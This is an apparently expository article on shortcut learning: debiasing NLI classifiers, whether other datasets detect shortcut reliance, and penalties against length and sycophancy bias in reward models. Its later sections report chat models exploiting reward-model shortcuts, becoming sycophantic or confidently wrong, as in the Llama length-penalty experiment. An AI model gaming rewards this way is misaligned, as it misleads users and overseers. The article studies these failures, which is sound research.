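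These gains cover both hypothesis-only cues and word overlap, and the original benchmark also improves in the second and last rows. Most published penalties improve only one challenge set, so these results are an advance on them. Adding the new examples to product of experts gained another two points on MNLI-hard and five on HANS, which suggests that the benefits of a penalty and better data only partly overlap.

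On the suite, which is a better measure of how far the improvement reaches, the average rose by 4.2 points with filtered MNLI. The largest gain, 13.4 points, was on a test whose scores track HANS almost exactly in every version of the experiment, so it adds little independent evidence. Without that test, the average gain is 2.7 points. Accuracy on one test of logical inference rose by 3.6 points, which is perhaps the best evidence in any of these studies that a model improved at something beyond the listed features. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on the other logic test and 0.1 on the stress test.

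BERT may have improved partly because it had more training data and learned indirectly from RoBERTa-large, a much stronger model, and not only because it learned fewer shortcuts. The new datasets have about 744,000 examples, compared with 383,000 in the original, and every generated example had passed a filter that used RoBERTa-large. A control with the same number of unfiltered generated examples would separate these effects, though Wu and colleagues warn that such data would strengthen the shortcuts.

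The gains were also smaller for stronger models. Averaged over five tests, they were 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge, a 2019 Google model. When RoBERTa-base trained on the debiased version of SNLI, its HANS score rose only from 65.3% to 66.9%, which is within ordinary variation between runs. All of these tests are challenge sets, so they don't show whether accuracy would also rise on an NLI dataset that wasn't designed to expose a model's weaknesses.

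### Can the other datasets detect a shortcut?

The results so far rest on the assumption that a dataset from another source is a fair test of robustness. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption for question answering, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, including some of the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and ranked them in two ways.

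One ranking used accuracy on SQuAD's validation set or on one of five other datasets. The other used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question or an answer of a typical length. The method for measuring reliance comes from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024). It divides SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can answer and those it can't, and measures the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

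They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The last column of the table is from a separate experiment, in which they trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its average reliance on the shortcuts in SQuAD.

| Dataset | Agreement with average shortcut ranking | Agreement on distance to question words | Agreement on answer length | Drop without shortcuts, after training on this dataset |
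|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD validation (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.47 | 3.2% |

Štefánik and colleagues give TriviaQA's agreement as 0.81 in one place and 0.87 in another. Recalculating it from their published scores gives 0.81.

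Two of the five outside datasets, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, were much worse for identifying robust models than SQuAD's own validation set. The NaturalQuestions ranking matched the shortcut ranking on only about 55% of model pairs. Tau values below about 0.5 could arise by chance, so neither dataset gave reliable information about how much the models relied on shortcuts. The differences among the top four rows mean little, because with ten models, taus of 0.70 and 0.81 differ by only two or three pairs.

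This can lead to a bad choice of model. T5-large had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% on questions the shortcuts couldn't answer, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-large, the model that relied least on the shortcuts.

Agreement also varies widely between shortcuts, which the average doesn't show. TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA have high average agreement mainly because scores on them track reliance on the distance to question words. Scores on none of the datasets tracked reliance on answer length, even though that shortcut had the largest effect on most models, with relative drops of 10% to 17%. On NaturalQuestions, models that relied more on answer length tended to score higher. A penalty that reduced this reliance could well have no visible effect on scores on any of these datasets, or a negative one.

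Shared shortcuts are one likely reason. RoBERTa-large learned SQuAD's shortcuts from each of the other datasets, and after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA it depended on them about five times as much as after training on SQuAD. When a test dataset has the same shortcuts as the training data, relying on them can raise an "out-of-distribution" score. But shared shortcuts can't explain everything, because TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models and nearly the worst for training a robust one. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting also matters. SearchQA's passages contain separators between search results and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, so a test on either may mostly measure how well a model handles the format.

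The measure of reliance may also be inaccurate, because questions that a shortcut can't answer may be harder for other reasons. A model that ignores the shortcut would then do worse on them too. This matters most for the models trained on other datasets, since SQuAD is unfamiliar to them and hard questions may lower their accuracy more.

The comparison also involves models of different sizes and designs, and a stronger model tends to do better on everything. That is probably why accuracy on SQuAD itself agreed so well with robustness. Someone testing a penalty compares two versions of the same model, which differ far less in general ability. A dataset that ranks ten different models well may still not be sensitive enough to detect the penalty's effect.

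### A minimum set of tests for a claim of transfer

1. **Count the shortcut in each dataset before testing.** For every outside dataset, find the share of examples where the feature points to the right answer, the share where it points to a wrong one and the share where it is absent. A bias-only model trained on the original data can do this for shortcuts that are hard to write as a rule. If it scores nearly as well on the outside dataset as on the original benchmark, the two share the shortcut, and a successful penalty should lower the score.

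2. **Write down the expected change.** Take f and l from balanced validation data if possible, or from the challenge set if not, and calculate w · f − r · l. With the HANS values used earlier, a dataset where the shortcut misleads on 10% of examples and helps on 30% should improve by about 1.3 points. If the expected change is smaller than the noise, choose another dataset.

3. **Use at least two outside datasets on which the baseline is well above chance.** Their texts and annotation methods should differ from those of the training data, so SNLI is a weak choice for a model trained on MNLI. Check a few dozen inputs for separators, references and other formatting that the model has never seen.

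4. **Report the three kinds of example separately.** A gain on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer means that the reduced reliance has carried over. Only a gain on examples without the feature suggests that the model has become better at the task, and most published evaluations don't report it.

5. **Include a challenge set for a shortcut that the penalty did not target.** A model can give up one spurious feature and take up another, as has happened in the training of reward models. For a penalty on word overlap in MNLI, the hypothesis-only cues in MNLI-hard would do.

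6. **Evaluate the same trained models everywhere, baseline included, with enough seeds.** If scores vary between runs by half a point, three runs of each model can detect a difference of about 1.5 points and ten runs one of about 0.7. Zero-shot scores can vary ten times as much, so they need many more runs or a more modest claim.

7. **Before recommending the method to others, repeat the comparison on a second task with a different kind of shortcut.** On the evidence from MNLI and CivilComments, the best method for one may be the worst of the candidates for the other.

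## Penalties in reward models and preference training

A classifier's test sets stay the same while researchers adjust the penalty, but when a chat model is trained on human preferences, the reward model has to score whatever the chat model produces. If the reward model has a shortcut, training moves the chat model towards responses that exploit it. A penalty on the reward model therefore has to work on text that did not exist when researchers chose the penalty.

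### From human preferences to a chat model

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone has marked the better one. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. If it gives the preferred response a score of r_w and the other r_l, the training loss is

L_pref = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% probability that people prefer the first response. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to write responses with high rewards, and charges it for moving away from the model it started as. The ideal solution is

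π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the starting model and β the size of the charge. With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, so even a small bonus for length changes what the model writes. A cheaper alternative, *best-of-N*, samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Length, agreement with the user and formatting all predict which response people prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the evidence. Always choosing the longer response matches about 57% of the human choices in two preference datasets, and whether a response matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of preference. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the top-ranked model scored 89.0% when length and formatting favoured the better response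 and 46.6% when they favoured the worse one.

Unlike the shortcuts in NLI, these features can cause the label. An annotator may choose a response because it agrees with them, and collecting more labels from the same people won't remove that link. Calling such a feature spurious is therefore a judgement about what the chat model should be rewarded for. That judgement is harder to make for length, because longer answers often contain more information.

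### Subtracting a feature from the reward

The simplest penalty leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward that the chat model receives:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · n/100

Here n is the number of tokens in the response. At λ = 8, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points and one of 150 tokens loses 12. Other methods change the reward model itself. ODIN (2024) trains one output to correlate with length and another to be uncorrelated with it, then discards the length output. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) uses a product of experts in which a small model absorbs the length signal.

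A uniform length penalty is wrong for prompts that need a long answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) tested a length-balanced training set and a two-output model like ODIN. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Sycophancy has no token count to subtract. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on the reward model's activations to produce a sycophancy score S, and used

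R′ = R − λ · S

Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty weight λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward. For each of 300 poems, the chat model OpenChat-3.5 generated up to 32 feedback responses. They used the reward to select the best of N responses, and GPT-4 judged how sycophantic the selected feedback was. With the reward model UltraRM, sycophancy rose with N under the original reward and fell under the penalised one. With Starling-RM, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. They did not measure the quality of the selected feedback, so a reward that favoured harsh but useless comments could have passed the same test.

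Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the maximum mean discrepancy penalty from earlier to the reward model's representation f. They divide the responses into bins by the value of the spurious feature, such as length, and minimise

L = L_pref + λ · Σ MMD(f in bin m, f in bin m′)

with the sum running over pairs of bins. They tried both overall matching and matching within labels, which here are "preferred" and "rejected". On Yelp and IMDB reviews with a planted link between a concept and the sentiment, overall matching reduced the chat model's bias and raised its accuracy. Matching within labels lowered accuracy on IMDB by up to 21 points, although Lamparth and colleagues note that some of the unpenalised models scored below 50%, so training may simply have failed there.

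### Separating the reward from everything else

All these penalties need someone to name the feature first. CausalRM, the method that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to avoid this. It splits the reward model's hidden state h into a "causal" part z_c and a "non-causal" part z_n, and only z_c feeds the reward. The encoder minimises

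L = L_pref + λ₁ · K(z_c) + λ₂ · ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₃ · K(z_n) − λ₄ · L_adv

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information each part can hold. The vector ĥ is a reconstruction of h from both parts, so the encoder can't simply discard information. L_adv is the loss of an adversary trained to predict the preference from z_n, and gradient reversal works as it does in adversarial removal.

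Yang and colleagues tested the method on maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on open-ended dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B. Their evaluation included five maths datasets and four dialogue datasets from outside the training distribution. They report more accurate reward models, better chat models after reinforcement learning, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

The argument for why the method works has a gap, because nothing in the loss identifies length as non-causal. Length predicts the preference labels, so the adversary pushes it out of z_n, and the reconstruction term then encourages the encoder to keep it in z_c, which the reward depends on. The limit on z_c mostly removes information that doesn't help predict preferences, so a strong shortcut could survive. Any benefit may come from that limit rather than from separating causes from shortcuts.

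Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, give conditions for separating spurious features from legitimate ones. Their first theorem requires a record of the spurious feature, and recovers the part of the representation that is statistically independent of it. If that feature is length, this would also discard thoroughness when thorough answers tend to be long. The second theorem needs no such record, but requires several annotators with different preferences. Every annotator must care about all the legitimate features, and no spurious feature may influence every annotator, so length cannot be distinguished from quality if they all like long answers.

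Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead try to measure what the reward *should* depend on. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from the response. The decoder's squared error s is low when the response addresses the prompt. It enters the preference loss as follows, with w for the preferred response and l for the rejected one:

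L = −log σ((r_w − r_l) + k · (s_w − s_l))

The added term lowers the reward for a response that drifts off topic, even though its sign seems to favour the response with the larger error. The reward model has to cancel the term to fit the labels, so it learns the ordinary reward minus k · s.

On a test set built from 300 preference pairs, the decoder preferred the original response to a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Training with the extra term raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 83.2% to 86.8%. In best-of-N selection, the method produced shorter responses with higher length-controlled win rates.

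However, the decoder was no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the decoder adds information the labels lack. The result also weakens their argument that the penalty widens the reward gap in the right direction, because that argument assumes preferred responses usually have the lower error. Safety refusals are also a problem because they can look off topic, so the penalty is switched off when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

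### Training on preferences without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs directly. It uses the preference loss above with an implicit reward, r̂ = β · log(π/π₀), which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a length term:

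L = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l + α · (n_w − n_l))

This is a product of experts with length as the bias-only model, so the chat model learns less from pairs in which the longer response was preferred. In the ideal case, training produces the same model as reinforcement learning would with α · n subtracted from the reward.

Checking the model's own responses matters because, under ordinary DPO, the implicit reward was only weakly correlated with length on the preference data but substantially correlated with it on responses that the trained model wrote. The penalty shortened the responses, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward on the model's own responses in 11 of 12 penalised settings. On a summarisation task at one value of β, the penalty also reduced how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones, from about 56% to 45%. Changes at other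 values of β were within the noise, and each setting had only one training run.

The training objective might affect how much a model learns shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs of responses. The researchers planted spurious correlations in 10% or 90% of the training data for three kinds of synthetic task: maths, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions from a document.

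Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level. DPO and KTO held up relatively well on maths, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex, long-context tasks. None of the three is a reliable substitute for dealing with the shortcut, and their ranking on one task may not hold on another, as with the debiasing methods for MNLI and CivilComments.

### Reward bias substitution

A penalty on one feature can change how much a chat model uses another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, and argue that the usual tests can't detect it. They define a reward model's reliance on a list of features Φ, such as length and confidence, as

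g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ · E[ΦR]

These are the coefficients from a linear regression of the reward on the features. The averages run over an *audit distribution*, the fixed collection of responses on which someone examines the reward model. The standard penalty on feature i then subtracts its share of the reward:

R′ = R − g_i · φ_i

On the audit data, the coefficient for feature i is now exactly zero and the others are unchanged, so a check on the same data will always pass. This definition also measures only an association, unlike the editing tests for classifiers. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses with bullet points, and bullet points aren't on the list of features, the regression may attribute their effect to length.

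The outcome depends on whether training the chat model on R′ instead of R raised or lowered the true reward, and whether it changed the average of any other spurious feature.

| Outcome | True reward | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Unchanged |
| Contaminated success | Rises | Changed |
| Substitution | Unchanged or falls | Changed |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |
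| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A sixth label, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers penalties whose effect depends on the audit data researchers used to build them. For example, a length penalty fitted to human judgements may have a different effect from one fitted to a language model's judgements.

### A worked example

The linear model in the paper's appendix shows how substitution can occur. Suppose length, confidence and quality are jointly normal in the starting model's responses, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is quality alone, but the learned reward is length + confidence + quality. Suppose also that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, because hedging makes answers longer and less confident. Length and quality have a correlation of 0.3, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

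With β = 1, adding one point of reward per unit of a feature raises that feature's average by 1 and every other feature's average by its correlation with the rewarded feature. Average length under the learned reward is therefore 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A length penalty removes the first term of the reward.

| Average in the trained model's responses | Without penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
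| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality (the true reward) | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The penalty shortens the responses, but confidence doubles and quality falls. The reward for confidence is unchanged, but the penalty has removed a reward for length that had been limiting confidence and incidentally improving quality.

The paper's definition counts a change in either direction as substitution. In its numerical examples, the two spurious features are positively correlated, so penalising the first makes the second weaker, and the paper still classifies the result as substitution when the true reward doesn't improve. Readers therefore need to know the direction of the change to tell whether one bias has replaced another.

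### Why a fixed test set can't separate the outcomes

The impossibility proof uses the same linear model, and the three features are uncorrelated in the audit data. The proof fixes the learned reward, the true reward and the length penalty, and varies only the correlations in the starting chat model's responses.

| Correlation of length with the second spurious feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second feature | Change in true reward | Outcome |
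|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | −0.5 | Slightly below 0 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed from the audit data must be identical in all four rows because its inputs are the same, even if it uses the true reward of every audit response. Adding more features or examples to the audit data doesn't change this, as long as the responses come from somewhere other than the chat model. Reversing the sign of the 0.5 in the second and third rows makes the second feature rise instead of fall, so the proof also works for the stricter meaning of substitution.

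Other evidence suggests that audit scores are moderately informative, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem is about guarantees. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a chat model against each. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

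There is also an exception when the audit responses come from the starting chat model. If β is known, weighting each response by exp(R/β) gives an estimate of what the trained model would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on both trained models is enough to identify the outcome. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe the true reward and no complete list of spurious features exists.

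### The length-penalty experiment

To see whether substitution happens in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with the length penalty given earlier. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. They trained for 600 steps at three penalty strengths, including zero, using four random seeds for each strength.

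They then asked the models trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them estimate the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability. In the table, AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
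| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, the model was more confident and much less accurate. The unpenalised runs showed neither change, so the penalty caused both, not reinforcement learning in general. The penalty would have looked successful on response length and MMLU alone. The measure of sycophancy in the last row didn't change significantly.

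The evidence that the penalty shifted optimisation pressure from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so the fall in accuracy accounts for most of the growing mismatch between them. The penalty may have damaged the model's ability to answer trivia questions in some other way, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. Other studies have found that reward models favour confident wording, but the researchers didn't test whether this preference caused the change here. They also didn't measure whether the penalised models refused more questions.

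The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one chat model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The classification also depends on treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward. If MMLU were used instead, the same runs would count as neutral substitution, with no loss.

### Testing published penalties again

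Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. *One Bias After Another* (2026), by a team that overlaps with Lamparth's, removes a length direction from the reward model's last hidden state. For each prompt, each reward model chose among 64 responses from a small Llama model.

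The first method reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. This pooled figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and there the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. A judge compared the responses selected by the corrected and uncorrected rewards, adjusting for length. The correction helped with two reward models, hurt with two and made no clear difference with the fifth, and every win rate was within two percentage points of 50%.

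The second method did better. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models. It won 51.5% to 54.4% of the comparisons for four of them, but only 46.2% for the fifth.

Their survey of 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training found none with enough evidence to certify success. The true reward fell in at least one setting in five of them, including the two re-tested above. Another twelve reported better results from the trained or selected responses, but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the method's effect on the true reward. None of the 30 measured the chat model's confidence. Most of these methods may well work, because the survey's finding is about missing measurements.

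### The case for penalising one feature

Many of the survey's entries are encouraging. In the original tests of post-hoc calibration, training on the corrected rewards raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for two Llama 3 models and about 7 points for two Gemma 2 models. Chat models trained with ODIN beat those trained on an ordinary reward at the same response length, although a later reimplementation found no advantage. FiMi-RM, a 2026 method that fits a curve to the length bias, improved the win rate and produced shorter responses in all seven settings tested.

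Single-feature penalties also take little compute and are easy to inspect. Length bias is smooth enough that a simple correction often removes much of it, and a user who finds the responses too long benefits from shorter ones even if some other feature has shifted a little. A contaminated success, in the terms of the table above, still improves the measure that matters most. Penalising several features at once doesn't avoid the problem either, because a joint penalty still doesn't cover features that nobody listed.

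The objection is strongest when the penalised feature is closely tied to something important. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a tie between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight chat models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. But when the researchers asked the same models for a one-word verdict, sycophantic verdicts were not reliably associated with the length of the open-ended response, and sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

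### What to test

The paper's recommendations amount to testing the chat model as well as the reward model:

1. **Generate new responses with and without the penalty.** Best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement-learning run is enough. Compare responses to the same prompt, since those are the comparisons that selection and training make.
2. **Measure quality in more than one way.** Include open-ended factual questions, because multiple-choice accuracy alone would have missed the damage in the Llama experiment. If a language model judges the responses, its instructions should not resemble the reward that the chat model was trained on.
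3. **Track features that the penalty didn't target.** Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and hedging, refusals and formatting are sensible additions. The strongest claim this can support is that no substitution occurred among the features measured.
4. **Try partial penalties.** If subtracting half the estimated length effect improves quality and subtracting all of it doesn't, the penalty was too strong. If every amount makes things worse, as in the worked example, the penalty is removing something useful and a smaller λ won't fix it.
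5. **Report the spread of the rewards before and after.** Halving every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β, so a penalty that shrinks the rewards can look effective merely because the chat model has changed less.
6. **Repeat the comparison with a second starting model from a different family, and fit the penalty to a second source of judgements.** The proof needed only a change of starting model to turn a success into a failure.
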